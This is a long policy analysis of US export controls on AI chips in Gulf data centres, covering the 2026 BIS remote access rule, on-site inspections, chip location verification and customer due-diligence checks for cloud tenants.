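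Military users face older rules that have no minimum size. The rules on chemical, biological and missile work in the 2009 opinion still apply, and BIS has since added military-intelligence work to the activities that an American may not knowingly support. BIS also warned in May 2025 that a foreign operator that trains a model for the Chinese armed forces could be added to the Entity List. The law is strictest about military users, but they are also the users an honest operator is least likely to notice. A front company in Dubai doesn't change what is allowed, though it may keep the operator from knowing about the military use, and most of these rules require that knowledge.

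### Whether BIS had the power to do this

BIS gets its authority from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets it regulate exports, re-exports and in-country transfers of items under American jurisdiction. The Act does not mention remote access. In January 2026, the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 to pass the Remote Access Security Act, which would add remote access to the 2018 Act and let BIS control the use of a chip over a network, whether or not anyone exports or transfers the chip.

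Opponents of the November rule can cite that vote to argue that hundreds of members of Congress would not have voted to give BIS a power it already had. BIS had also told companies since 2009 that supplying computing capacity was outside its regulations, and as late as May 2026 it told bona fide operators that they could continue operating. Morrison Foerster calls the rule's assertions about the legal status of earlier deployments "significant but contestable".

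The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) calls its new control "a logical extension of existing controls", and for new exports it has a good case. BIS has long required licences for ordinary goods when the exporter knows they are going into a missile or a weapons laboratory, and a data centre for Chinese AI companies is an end use in the same sense. The bill does not necessarily mean that BIS lacks this power, because Congress sometimes passes laws to settle doubt about a power an agency may already have.

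BIS has a weaker legal case for controlling chips that are already abroad. It has to argue that an operator in Abu Dhabi "transfers" a chip by accepting a new customer, even though the owner, the building and the machine stay the same. The regulations support this argument because they define a transfer to include a change of end use. But BIS wrote that definition, and a court might question whether Congress meant "transfer" to cover this. The case is weakest for requiring existing services to get a licence within 90 days, because even their end use has not changed.

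Officials at the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to issue it, according to the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." The outside drafting is probably a weaker ground for a lawsuit than the wording of the Act, because the Commerce Department issued the rule in its own name. It may help explain why the rule switches between "entity" and "companies".

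An operator would find it hard to sue BIS because the Act exempts export rules from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, the law companies normally use to challenge agencies. The operator would have to bring a constitutional claim, argue that BIS had plainly exceeded its powers, or wait for a penalty and contest it. Few Gulf companies that depend on BIS for their next shipment of chips will want to sue.

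The Remote Access Security Act would remove most of the doubt for the future, and it would also cover a case that the November rule apparently misses. A chip that stays in Texas has never been exported, so a Chinese company can rent it without triggering section 744.24, and an American cloud provider could move a large Chinese tenant from Dubai to Texas. The House has passed the bill, but the Senate must also pass it and the president must sign it before it becomes law. If that does not happen before the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, the bill lapses.

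## Checking the site and the chips

An American export control officer needs the host government's consent and the operator's cooperation to inspect a data centre in Abu Dhabi. Operators usually cooperate because they want more chips or have signed an agreement. What an inspector can see therefore depends first on the terms that Gulf operators have accepted.

### What Gulf operators have agreed to

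In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, and the two companies signed an assurance agreement developed in consultation with the American and Emirati governments. They said its aims include security and compliance with export controls, but did not publish the text. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told Reuters the next month that Microsoft could seek financial penalties through arbitration in London if G42 broke its promises. As G42's investor and business partner, however, Microsoft has commercial reasons to settle any breach quietly.

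The licences of November 2025 gave the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) more direct control. The Commerce Department made the sales to G42 and Humain conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements". It had not published these requirements by January 2026, when the Middle East Institute urged it to do so. The BIS *Annual Report to Congress* for fiscal year 2025 says only that the UAE and Saudi Arabia can invest in American chips "under strong security conditions". BIS can enforce such conditions with fines or by refusing the next licence, but outsiders cannot check whether an operator is meeting them.

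The terms for selling chips to China itself are easier to read, because BIS published a set of them in the Federal Register in January 2026. They require the recipient to screen its customers to prevent unauthorised remote access, and they cap shipments of a product to China and Macau at half the volume sold for use in the United States.

#### The validated data centre programme

The BIS rule that created the Data Center Validated End User programme (Federal Register, 2024) is the most detailed public account of what the US government might ask of a foreign data centre. An operator that passes a review can receive chips without a separate licence for each shipment. In return, it gives BIS far more information than an ordinary buyer would.

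An applicant must list its current and potential customers and describe its links to companies on US restricted lists. It must also submit plans for physical security, staff access, activity logging and managing tenants' accounts, along with a breakdown of how much computing power each kind of use needs. Its national government must give the US government assurances about the safe use of the technology. The operator must accept on-site reviews by US officials, who look for misuse of computing resources as well as missing equipment.

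Once approved, the operator reports to BIS every six months. Each report includes, as appropriate, an inventory of the chips, their arrival dates and recipients, a description of how the computing power is used, and a list of customers with each one's use. BIS can add conditions, such as a ban on access by people working for "entities and/or countries of concern" or a cap on the computing power such entities may have. The operator may move chips within the country only to another of its own approved sites.

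These reports would come close to showing who is using the chips. They depend on the operator's honesty and on how much it knows about its customers, but an inspector could compare them with the operator's records during a visit.

In January 2025 the AI Diffusion Rule split the programme into a "universal" version for companies from close partner countries and a "national" version for most others. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the new requirements included FedRAMP High, the strictest standard American agencies use for unclassified cloud services. The chips' owner had to apply. If it could not vouch for everything itself, it had to name the other companies that ran the building, guarded it or controlled the software, and BIS could demand written assurances from them. This arrangement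 would suit a project like Stargate UAE, where several companies share the work. The November 2026 rule removed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, so an applicant should check which version of the programme now applies.

#### What lapsed in July 2026

Approved UAE recipients have been free of their earlier licence conditions since July 2026, including, as Just Security noted, the limits on Chinese remote access. Section 750.7 of the EAR released them, because it frees exporters and foreign recipients from licence conditions once the same goods no longer need a licence. The validated data centre programme has a similar clause. BIS can still punish breaches from before the change.

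Humain's conditions are unaffected, because exports to Saudi Arabia still need a licence. The conditions on Emirati companies outside the approved list are also unaffected, at least while those companies need licences. The Microsoft agreement is a separate contract and probably remains in force, although its unpublished text could include a clause that ends it. BIS can attach new conditions to any licence it grants under the remote access rule, but only operators above that rule's threshold need one.

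#### Nvidia's 51 per cent condition

Nvidia has reportedly set its own limit, requiring cloud providers to sell at least 51 per cent of their services to non-Chinese companies. Stan (2026), in *Nvidia tells cloud partners to cap Chinese business at 49%, FT reports*, relays this from a *Financial Times* report of 3 November, which cites five people familiar with the matter. Nvidia's sales staff gave the instruction verbally, and it covers only new contracts. Nvidia neither confirmed nor denied the report. According to ServerNews' *NVIDIA ограничила сотрудничество облачных провайдеров с Китаем* (2026), the condition applies to all of Nvidia's customers, not only to data centres in Asia. If so, it would also cover G42 and Humain.

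The condition is loose. If an operator with 35,000 GB300s sold 49 per cent of its capacity to Chinese companies, those companies would have the use of 17,150 chips with an aggregate TPP of about 1.03 billion, or 86 times the threshold in the remote access rule. It is also unclear whether Nvidia means 51 per cent of revenue, chips or hours, and whether the share applies to each site or to the whole company. If it applies to the whole company, a provider with many customers in Europe might be able to fill a Gulf site with Chinese tenants and still comply.

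Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tells data center operators to limit business from Chinese customers* points out that operators would have to track the Chinese share of their business themselves. This tracking may be the limit's most useful effect, because an operator has to classify its customers by nationality before it can calculate the share. Nvidia can enforce the limit by withholding future chips, though it loses a sale each time.

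| Terms | Public? | Who can enforce them | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and G42 assurances, 2024 | Only in outline | Microsoft, through arbitration | Probably still in force |
| G42's licence conditions, 2025 | No | BIS | Lapsed in July 2026, except for earlier breaches |
| Humain's licence conditions, 2025 | No | BIS | In force |
| Validated data centre programme | Yes, apart from each operator's own conditions | BIS | Binds only operators that join |
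| Nvidia's 51 per cent condition | Only through press reports | Nvidia | New contracts only |

### Delivery records

A physical check starts with paperwork, because an inspector needs to know how many chips should be in a building to tell whether any are missing. The manufacturer has a list of serial numbers for each order. The exporter, freight company and customs office have records of the shipment, and the operator should have a receipt showing when each server arrived.

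Suppose these records show that an operator received 36 GB300 racks with 72 GPUs each, or 2,592 in all. The inspector finds 2,520 GPUs in the racks and 40 in the spare parts store, and the operator has papers for 24 sent away for repair. That leaves eight GPUs unaccounted for, which would fit in two of a rack's slide-in trays. Someone may have stolen them, or the repair department may have failed to record a swap. The inspector would ask the manufacturer whether it had received GPUs with the eight missing serial numbers and whether their replacements had new ones.

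Delivery records are most reliable when the manufacturer sells directly to a well-known operator. They are less reliable when goods pass through a chain of distributors, since each company usually knows only the next buyer and any of them can forge a document. In *United States v. Liaw*, prosecutors allege that three people conspired to send $2.5 billion worth of Super Micro servers to China through intermediary companies in Southeast Asia, according to BIS's annual report. If so, the servers were never meant for the companies named as buyers, and counting the chips in a large, established data centre would not have exposed the scheme.

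### Visits by export control officers

BIS calls its inspections end-use checks. It can visit before deciding on a licence, to see whether the buyer is genuine, or after shipment, to see whether the goods arrived and how the recipient is using them. It checks unlicensed as well as licensed exports, so it can still visit G42 after the change of July 2026.

The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement* (2026) describes how a check works. A specialist picks a shipment after studying export records, licences and intelligence reports. BIS notifies the foreign government, the company or both, and arranges the visit through the US embassy. An officer then goes to the site, looks for the goods, collects evidence and recommends one of three ratings:

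- "favorable" if the recipient is complying with the terms;
- "unfavorable" if there are signs of diversion, unauthorised use or another violation;
- "unverified" if the officer cannot complete the check, for example because the company refuses entry or the goods cannot be found.

A supervisor in the United States makes the final decision. An unfavourable rating should put the company on an internal watch list and start an investigation. A company that BIS cannot verify should also go on the watch list, and staff should nominate it for the public Unverified List, which makes it harder for American exporters to supply the company. Public listing is the main pressure BIS can put on an operator that refuses a visit.

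#### How many inspectors there are

BIS completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries in fiscal year 2025, which ended that September. It carried out 54 before a licence decision and 1,786 after shipment. The year before, it completed over 1,400 checks in 60 countries, according to bill text on Congress.wiki. The annual report does not break down the 2025 total by country or product, so it does not show how many checks took place at Gulf data centres.

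Export control officers stationed abroad did about 88 per cent of the checks. BIS had 12 of these officers in June 2025, when its head was asking Congress for 30, according to Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025). Mondaq's *More Guards, No Guides* gives the number as 25 in the fiscal year 2027 budget request, which seeks to raise it to more than 65. The 2025 workload comes to about 135 checks per officer with 12 officers, or more than one every two working days, and would be about 65 each with 25. These officers cover everything from machine tools to aircraft parts, and they spend part of their time dealing with foreign governments and companies.

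The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has also asked for more money. The *BIS FY2026 Congressional Budget Submission* (2025) sought $239 million for defence-related work, about twice the amount enacted for fiscal year 2024, and called end-use checks a critical element of that work. For 2027, BIS requested $450 million in total, up from $235 million the year before, according to Mondaq's *BIS Seeks Significant Funding Increase for FY 2027*. The plan includes 290 enforcement agents and 38 specialised engineers. BIS wants the engineers for licence decisions and technical testimony, but their skills would also be useful in Gulf inspections, because an officer who can match serial numbers may not be able to interpret a cluster's usage logs.

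More staff will not help much if BIS chooses the wrong sites. GAO, Congress's audit office, found that BIS had 585 funded positions but no long-term workforce plan. The Inspector General's audit of checks related to Russia and Belarus in fiscal years 2022 and 2023 found that most of the specialists it interviewed did not know about or use the bureau's main guide to choosing high-risk shipments. One searched the past 12 months of records, while another searched the past five years. The specialists worked through millions of lines of data in spreadsheets, largely by hand, and did not record why they chose particular shipments.

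Of the 676 checks in that group, BIS rated 544 favourable and 38 unfavourable. It rated the other 94, about one in seven, unverified because the officer could not establish what had happened to the goods. Staff did not always open an investigation after an unfavourable rating or complete the required steps after an unverified one. These failures concerned another region, and the checks predate the Gulf's large chip orders, so BIS may do better with a few well-known data centres in Abu Dhabi and Riyadh. But it would be using the same system unless it has since replaced it.

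Advance notice of a visit lets an operator hide an undeclared Chinese tenant, and extra officers cannot solve this problem. The operator can pause the tenant's job in minutes and restart it when the officer leaves, so an officer who only looks at the machines would see nothing wrong. Advance notice is less useful for hiding missing chips, because an operator that has sent away a hundred racks would struggle to bring them back before the visit.

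### Counting racks and serial numbers

An inspector can count a large cluster quickly. G42's 35,000 licensed GB300s would need 487 racks. At one minute per rack, the count would take about eight hours.

Counting racks gives the number of GPUs only if every rack is full. A full rack has 18 computing trays with four GPUs each, but from the aisle an empty tray may look much like a working one. The inspector should therefore choose some trays on the day of the inspection, have a technician open them, and compare the serial numbers with the delivery list. If the operator knows in advance which trays will be opened, it can prepare them.

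Labels are easy to copy, so a better check uses the unique, secret cryptographic key inside each recent Nvidia data centre GPU. The inspector's computer sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with its key, and the computer checks the signature against Nvidia's records. A dummy with a copied label cannot produce the signature. The operator also cannot replay an old signature, because the inspector sends a new number each time.

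The operator's cooperation also matters because the software has to run on machines that tenants may be using. A tenant with bare-metal servers also controls the operating system. The operator could reserve a short maintenance period for the test, or the contract could require tenants to allow it.

### Satellite images and electricity

Satellites can monitor a site between visits, without the operator's permission. Their images show new buildings, cooling equipment and electrical substations, and repeated images show whether construction has stopped. Just Security used such images to judge that work on the Stargate UAE campus was continuing during the war. However, the images cannot show how many chips are inside a building, and they will be less useful if the UAE moves part of its capacity underground.

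Electricity data give more direct evidence of the chips at a site. By the Middle East Institute's ratio, 35,000 chips need about 70 MW when busy. If a site that should have 35,000 chips never used more than 35 MW, an inspector would have good reason to ask whether all the chips were there. The operator might truthfully reply that it had too few customers or was still installing the racks.

The site's power meter can't reliably detect small losses of chips. Two hundred GB300s, the most that fit under the remote access threshold, need about 0.4 MW, or 0.6 per cent of the site's total, and a hot afternoon could change the cooling load by more than that. The meter also gives the same reading for a tenant in Beijing as for one in Abu Dhabi if they run the same workload.

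### Measuring where a chip is

Location verification is meant to establish where a chip is without an on-site inspection. A chip's internet address is poor evidence, because its owner can route traffic through another country. Signal delay is harder to fake, since no message can travel faster than light.

The test needs a trusted server at a known place, often called a landmark. The landmark sends the chip a random number and times how long the signed reply takes to return. The message has to travel both ways, and the chip needs some time to sign it, so:

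maximum distance = signal speed × (round-trip time − signing time) ÷ 2

Light travels about 300 kilometres per millisecond in a vacuum, while signals in glass fibre travel about 200. A cautious inspector uses the higher speed to work out how far away the chip could be, because a cheat might have a faster radio link. The inspector should also subtract only the shortest time in which the chip could sign the message, since subtracting too much would make the chip seem closer than it might be.

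Suppose a landmark in Abu Dhabi gets a valid reply after 4 milliseconds, and the chip needs at least 1 millisecond to sign. The chip can be no more than 300 × 3 ÷ 2 = 450 kilometres away. It cannot be in Shenzhen, about 6,000 kilometres from Abu Dhabi, because the message would need at least 40 milliseconds to get there and back. It cannot be in Riyadh either, but it could be in Doha or southern Iran, so this measurement rules out China without proving that the chip is in the UAE. Landmarks in other cities would narrow the area, because the chip has to be within range of all of them.

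A slow reply narrows down the chip's location much less. If congestion stretched the round trip to 50 milliseconds, the chip could be up to 7,350 kilometres away, a range that includes both Abu Dhabi and Beijing. The inspector would have to repeat the test and use the fastest reply. An operator can make a chip seem farther away by delaying its answer, but it cannot make a distant chip seem closer by forwarding the message, because forwarding takes time.

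To fake a nearby location, a smuggler would have to extract the chip's secret key and put it in a device near the landmark, or tamper with the landmark itself. Disconnecting the chip is easier. A disconnected chip sends no reply, but neither does a broken chip or one on a closed government network, so BIS would have to send an officer to find out why the chip was silent.

In December 2025 Reuters reported that Nvidia had built location software of this kind. The software uses the chips' security features and the delay in communicating with Nvidia's servers, and was to be available first for Blackwell chips. Nvidia described it as optional for customers, so a smuggler could leave it off. It would be most useful to BIS if export licences required it, because an operator that refused to run it would then be in breach even if nobody could find the chips.

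The Chip Security Act would make such checks compulsory. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the bill in May 2025, and members of the House introduced a companion version. As introduced, the bill would require exported advanced AI chips to have some form of location verification within 180 days of enactment. Licence holders would also have to tell BIS if they learned that a chip had gone to the wrong place or user, or that someone had tampered with it. Like the Remote Access Security Act, the bill lapses if it is not law by 3 January 2027.

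Even a compulsory location test would show only where the chip is. A GPU in Abu Dhabi still responds to the landmark server in 4 milliseconds when a customer logs in to it from Beijing.

### Whether counting racks makes Gulf exports safe

In June 2025 David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, argued that officials could easily check that exported AI chips are where they should be, because AI servers come in racks that are eight feet tall and weigh two tons.

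This is a good argument when the concern is smuggling from a large Gulf data centre. To steal 7,200 GB300s, a thief would have to remove 100 racks, or empty them tray by tray, and then get the equipment out of the country. The racks also need liquid cooling and heavy electrical connections, so the thief would need a specialised building at the destination. With a complete delivery list and occasional surprise checks inside the trays, BIS could be fairly confident of noticing a theft on that scale.

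The argument is less convincing for older equipment. An eight-GPU H100 server weighs about 130 kilograms and fits on a pallet, so a distributor can resell one without dismantling a cluster. Microsoft's chips in the UAE include H100s and A100s, but a company of its size has good inventory systems and much to lose. Smaller buyers pose a greater risk, because their servers might never reach the address on the invoice.

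Sacks's argument does not address remote access. Suppose G42 rents all 487 of its racks to an Emirati ministry on Monday, and on Tuesday rents three of them to a company in Beijing instead. An inspector who visits on both days counts 487 racks, reads the same serial numbers and gets the same location results. The only differences are in the software that assigns chips to tenants and in a contract that may be kept off site. Those three racks are enough to cross the threshold in the remote access rule.

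Remote access may make it more likely that a count finds all the chips still on site. A Chinese company that can rent chips in Abu Dhabi has less reason to buy smuggled ones, and an operator earning money from that company has a strong incentive to keep its chips in place.

The administration later addressed this gap. When the Bureau of Industry and Security announced the remote access rule in November 2026, it said cloud computing had made it "increasingly possible to access advanced American computing capabilities remotely", including through data centres outside the restricted countries. An officer enforcing that rule would still start by counting the racks, because the number and type of chips determine how much computing power the operator has to account for. The officer would then need to ask for the tenant list, the contracts and the record of which accounts used which chips.

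## Identifying the customer

The tenant list that an export control officer requests can be no more reliable than the know-your-customer (KYC) checks the provider made when it opened each account. Banks have made such checks for decades, but cloud companies have had less reason to. In 2021, the Commerce Department asked American cloud providers what they collected from new customers. The replies showed no common practice beyond collecting an e-mail address and a means of payment, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024).

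### The steps of a check

Only large accounts justify the whole procedure, so small ones get automated checks. If a company registered in Dubai rents 400 H100s from an Abu Dhabi provider for a year at $3 per chip-hour, the contract is worth about $10.5 million, and a $20,000 investigation would add only 0.2 per cent to the cost. The same provider earns about $1,150 from somebody who rents one eight-chip server for a weekend, which is too little to justify a day of a lawyer's time.

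The provider first checks the passport of the person signing and calls the company, using a number it found itself, to confirm that the person works there. An automated document check costs a few dollars. These checks catch invented people and stolen identities, but a real employee of a front company will pass.

For a small fee, the provider can get an extract from the company register showing the customer's founding date, directors and stated business, and compare these with the order. A four-month-old trading firm with two employees would need to explain why it wants $10 million of computing. In guidance issued in May 2025, BIS told sellers to consider whether a new customer was founded after October 2022, when the chip controls began. But many honest start-ups are that young, and an old company can have new owners.

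Tracing ownership usually takes longest. If the chain runs through countries that keep their registers closed, the provider depends on documents from the customer, and an analyst may need days or weeks to check them. The 2024 proposal defined a beneficial owner as an individual who holds at least 25 per cent of the customer or has "substantial control" over it. Percentages alone can mislead. If someone owns 40 per cent of a holding company that owns 60 per cent of the customer, multiplying the two gives 24 per cent, just below the threshold. But the holding company controls the customer outright, and if its other shareholders are small and scattered, the person with 40 per cent probably controls both.

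US export law depends instead on where the customer's ultimate parent is headquartered. To find out, the provider follows the chain of parent companies to the top, then checks where that company's managers run it. A Shenzhen company whose largest shareholder has 12 per cent may have no beneficial owner under the 25 per cent test, yet it is headquartered in China. Conversely, a company run from Dubai and owned directly by two Chinese citizens has Chinese beneficial owners but is not headquartered in China. A provider that buys a standard ownership report designed for banks may therefore still not know whether it needs an export licence.

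A provider can easily compare the payer with the customer, because the bank already has the information. If a company in Shenzhen pays a Dubai customer's invoices, the provider should ask why. The comparison won't reveal the link if the Shenzhen company is the customer's parent and sends it the money first, which is how many groups fund their subsidiaries anyway.

Software can compare the names of the company, its owners and its directors with the Treasury's sanctions lists and the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) Entity List in seconds. Clearing false matches takes staff time, particularly for Chinese names, because many names written with different characters are spelled the same in Latin letters. Screening by name also misses a listed company's unlisted subsidiaries. In September 2025 BIS extended its restrictions to any firm at least 50 per cent owned, directly or indirectly, by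 listed parties in total, so a firm owned 30 per cent by one listed company and 25 per cent by another would be restricted. BIS's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025) suspended that extension until 9 November 2026. A provider has to check whether BIS has renewed the suspension before deciding how much weight to give these holdings.

The Entity List restricts exports, so renting chips to a listed customer is not automatically unlawful. However, a chip licence can forbid access by listed parties.

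Once the account is open, the provider can compare the IP addresses used to log in with the customer's stated location. The logs cost almost nothing to keep, but someone has to review them, and a customer can route its traffic through another country. Working hours are harder to disguise. When it is 9 a.m. in Beijing, it is 5 a.m. in Abu Dhabi, so regular activity at that hour is a reason to ask where the staff are. But Singapore has the same time as Beijing, so a customer with a real Singapore office produces the same pattern.

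#### Checking again during the contract

A customer's ownership can change after it has passed every check. Suppose a German company rents 1,000 H100s in Abu Dhabi, and a Shenzhen company buys the German company halfway through the contract. The tenant's name, staff and work may stay the same, but the data centre is now supplying 15.8 million TPP to a Chinese-headquartered entity, above the 12 million threshold in the remote access rule. The provider will learn of this in time only if the contract requires the tenant to report a change of ownership in advance. Morrison Foerster advises data centre operators to review their contracts as well as their customer checks in light of the rule.

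The lists also change. In November 2026 Malaysia urged data centre operators to cut links with seven companies newly added to a US blacklist, including Singapore-based Megaspeed, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Malaysia advises data centers to cut links with US blacklisted firms*. A provider can repeat the list check every night at almost no cost, but it cannot repeat the ownership investigation that often. It might do so once a year and whenever the tenant changes its payer, its directors or the size of its order.

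The provider also needs to decide in advance what to do when a check fails. The 2024 proposal would have required written procedures for refusing an account, monitoring it more closely while enquiries continued, or closing it, as well as a way for legitimate customers to correct mistakes. Without such procedures, a salesperson who earns commission on the contract is likely to make the decision.

### Customers whose papers are in order

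A subsidiary in a third country is often easy to identify because the parent does not want to hide it. Large Chinese companies list their subsidiaries in annual reports. It is harder to identify a company that moves its head office from Beijing to Singapore but leaves most of its engineers behind. The provider has to judge where the company is really run, using evidence such as where the senior managers live and where the board meets. A careful investigator would not accept a registered address in Singapore as enough evidence, but might accept the presence of a chief executive and a finance department there.

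US export rules give Chinese companies a particular reason to rent through such subsidiaries. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials consider licences for H200-class chips case by case when the buyer is in China, but start from a presumption of denial when the same company wants the chips for its Dubai subsidiary. The subsidiary may therefore find it much easier to rent chips in Dubai than to buy them there.

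A company can also be owned in one country and controlled from another. Kenyon (2026), in *For Compliance Teams*, cites a CBS News report that Nvidia was selling its most advanced chips to companies that were ostensibly American-owned but controlled by Chinese entities. Nvidia listed these companies as "preferred" or "elite" partners, according to the report. A lender can control a company it doesn't own through a large loan, and a customer can do so through a contract to buy nearly all of the company's output. A shareholder register doesn't list lenders or customers, so the provider has to ask who finances the tenant and who its main customers are.

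A joint venture may have no single controlling owner. For example, an Abu Dhabi venture that rents 1,000 H100s might be 51 per cent owned by an Emirati fund and 49 per cent by a Chinese company. The tenant is Emirati by headquarters and by majority ownership. But if the Chinese company's engineers use 800 of the chips for their own product, the company receives 12.7 million TPP, and the remote access rule covers computing power that a data centre provides "to or for" a Chinese-headquartered entity. The provider would need the shareholders' agreement to see who appoints the managers and who may use the equipment. Ventures usually treat this agreement as confidential, and a provider that insists on reading it may lose the contract to one that doesn't.

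When a data centre sells capacity to a reseller, the reseller is a genuine customer, but the data centre doesn't know who the reseller's customers are. The usual remedy is a contract that requires the reseller to check its customers, keep the records and let an auditor inspect them. Resellers are reluctant to give the data centre names, since it could then approach their customers directly. They could instead report each customer's ultimate parent company and the capacity it rents to an independent auditor. This works with one reseller, but in a chain of three, the last may be a small firm that only collects a signed declaration from its customer, and every company above it relies on that declaration.

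When a Gulf university holds the account for a research collaboration, a customer check can miss the Chinese user even if every step gives a correct answer. The provider can confirm that the university is real, pays its own bills, and is not owned by a Chinese company. It has no reason to request the collaboration agreement or the list of guest accounts unless it asks every academic customer about outside partners.

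### Two tenants with one parent

A provider can check two customers correctly and still miss that they are connected. In a hypothetical case, both customers rent capacity in the same Abu Dhabi data centre.

| | Tenant A | Tenant B |
|---|---|---|
| Registered in | Dubai | Singapore |
| Rents | 400 H100s | 100 GB300 GPUs |
| Aggregate TPP | 6.33 million | 6.00 million |
| Owner in the provider's file | A Cayman Islands company | A British Virgin Islands company |
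| Owner of that company, not in the file | A robotics firm in Shenzhen | The same robotics firm |

Each tenant has about half the computing power at which the provider needs a licence. Together they have 12.33 million TPP, 2.8 per cent over the threshold. Counting chips would not reveal this, because the tenants' combined 500 is well below the 757 H100s that a single Chinese company could use without exceeding the threshold. If tenant B's chips were from the older GB200 system, it would have 4 million TPP and the total would be 10.3 million, which is under the threshold. The provider therefore needs to know the exact chip model each tenant uses before it can add up their computing power.

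The provider also needs the name of each offshore owner's parent company. BIS has not made clear whether it counts unrelated Chinese customers together or separately. If it counts them together, the provider only has to find out that both tenants have a Chinese parent, but if it counts them separately, the provider also has to find out that the parent is the same. In either case, the provider needs the dates of both contracts, since tenant B might start only after tenant A has left, and needs to know whether either tenant is running an exempt recommender system.

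If the tenants do not disclose their parent's name, the provider may find the connection in its own records. The two companies might share a director or a bank account, or the same administrator might log in to both accounts. A shared address is weaker evidence, because hundreds of unrelated firms in a Dubai free zone can use one registered agent. None of this evidence helps if different sales teams keep the two companies' files and nobody compares them. A provider that built its systems to prevent such a comparison could find it hard to deny "knowledge" of the link.

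The same customer could instead spread its work over several sites. A single operator running them as linked data centres would have the figures to calculate the customer's total use. Splitting the work among unconnected operators may be lawful, but none of them would know about the customer's work with the others.

BIS could combine different operators' figures for the same customer if its licences required operators to report their large customers in a common format. That format could use the legal entity identifier, a 20-character code that banks already use for companies and whose public records usually include the ultimate parent. Companies supply those records themselves and can claim an exemption from naming their parent, so the identifier would help BIS match honest customers much more than dishonest ones. It would still help with companies that split their orders for ordinary business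 reasons, since they have no motive to lie.

### What American rules ask of providers

BIS and the Commerce Department have described customer checks in several documents since 2024, but most of them do not bind a Gulf operator.

| Document | Who checks | What they look for | Force in the Gulf, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal, January 2024 | US cloud providers and their resellers | Identity, owners, source of payment, login addresses | None |
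| Guidance, May 2025 | Chip sellers and cloud providers | Warning signs of diversion, and AI training for Chinese customers that could support weapons or military intelligence | Advice, though ignoring it could help prove "knowledge" |
| Rule on chip sales to China, January 2026 | Exporter, using information from the recipient | Military and listed users; remote users in China and seven other places | None directly, because it concerns chips going to China and Macau |
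| Remote access rule, November 2026 | Data centres, foundries and chip exporters | Direct or indirect Chinese ownership or control | Binding |

The 2024 proposal has the most detailed customer check. It grew out of an order that President Trump signed on 19 January 2021 to stop foreign hackers from renting American servers under false names. Providers would have collected each customer's name, address, telephone number, e-mail address and source of payment, and the IP addresses from which the customer used the account. They could have chosen how to verify this information, as long as they formed a "reasonable belief" about who each foreign customer and owner was. The Bureau of Industry and Security decided against requiring national identity numbers because it considered them too burdensome to check.

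A second order, from President Biden in October 2023, would have required American providers to make their foreign resellers run similar checks, and to report any foreign customer training a large AI model that could be used in cyberattacks.

The proposal never became a rule. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, describes it as neither enacted nor finalised, drawing on a copy from March 2025. Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, which removed much of the basis for the duties concerning resellers and AI training.

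Even if the rule had been finalized, it would have done little in Abu Dhabi. The Commerce Department intended to exclude American providers' foreign subsidiaries, after companies argued that including them would exceed the president's order. G42 is not an American provider, so the rule would not have covered a Dubai company reselling its cloud, though it would have covered one reselling an American company's.

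Some companies that commented on the plan in 2021 thought identity checks would be futile because skilled hackers know how to get past them. This is a fair criticism of checks on small accounts, where an attacker needs one server for a week and can then abandon it. It applies less to checks on a tenant that needs hundreds of chips for months. Such a tenant signs a contract, pays millions of dollars and talks to the provider's engineers, so it would have to maintain any false identity for much longer and in front of more people.

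The May 2025 BIS guidance describes warning signs that should make a company pause, rather than providing a standard form. One example is a data centre operator that cannot show it has the power and cooling for the chips it wants. Warning signs are easy to publish and update, but they leave a provider unsure how much checking is enough, and a company that wants the sale can nearly always find an innocent explanation for any one of them.

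In its January 2026 rule on chip sales to China, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) made know-your-customer (KYC) procedures a condition of a licence application. The Chinese recipient describes its procedures to the exporter, who passes the description to BIS with the required list of remote users. The procedures must keep out military users and listed parties, but ordinary Chinese companies are allowed. The weakness is that the exporter relies on the recipient for the facts it certifies, and the recipient relies on its tenants. BIS promises to "routinely confirm the accuracy" of relevant parts of these certifications, but it would have to do so inside China.

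Under that rule, a recipient that rents out the chips may not pass on the weights of a model trained on them to anyone not named in the licence application, unless BIS agrees. The same term would be useful in the Gulf, because customer checks alone cannot deal with a Chinese partner that never logs in and only receives the finished model. If BIS put the term in a Saudi licence, the operator would have to disclose that partner.

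For Gulf data centres, the main public duty is now the ownership check in the November 2026 rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) calls for "robust due diligence", but its summary of the rule gives no ownership percentage or list of documents. A cautious operator could take a percentage and a document list from the 2024 proposal, and also identify the customer's ultimate parent, which the proposal did not explicitly require. Operators have good reason to ask BIS for a fixed standard during the comment period, so that they know when they have investigated enough.

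Definitions of cloud service can leave another gap. A tenant may train a model without renting servers, by uploading its data to a managed service that handles the training. The think tank IAPS's brief on the pending bill, *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, points out that the Senate text covers only infrastructure rental and would miss such a customer. The House version covers managed platforms and apparently finished software as well. IAPS recommends adding the platforms, but warns that a definition covering all software would give the executive branch power over access to AI models. Whatever the Senate decides, a provider would be wise to run the same KYC check on customers who rent servers and those who use managed services, because both use the same chips.

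### User accounts at a university

Individual users of a university supercomputer such as KAUST's Shaheen III have an account but no contract, and they pay no bill. Company registers don't help identify them, so the computing centre has to rely on what it asks people when they apply.

In a sound procedure, the centre examines the project and the people separately. The lead researcher describes the work, its funding and any outside partners, and receives a budget of computing hours. Each team member then applies for a personal account, listing their employer, home institution and any other current posts. The centre checks the institutions against the Entity List and sends doubtful cases to the university's export control office. Accounts expire after a year so that people who have left do not keep their access. For a few hundred users, this work might occupy one or two staff.

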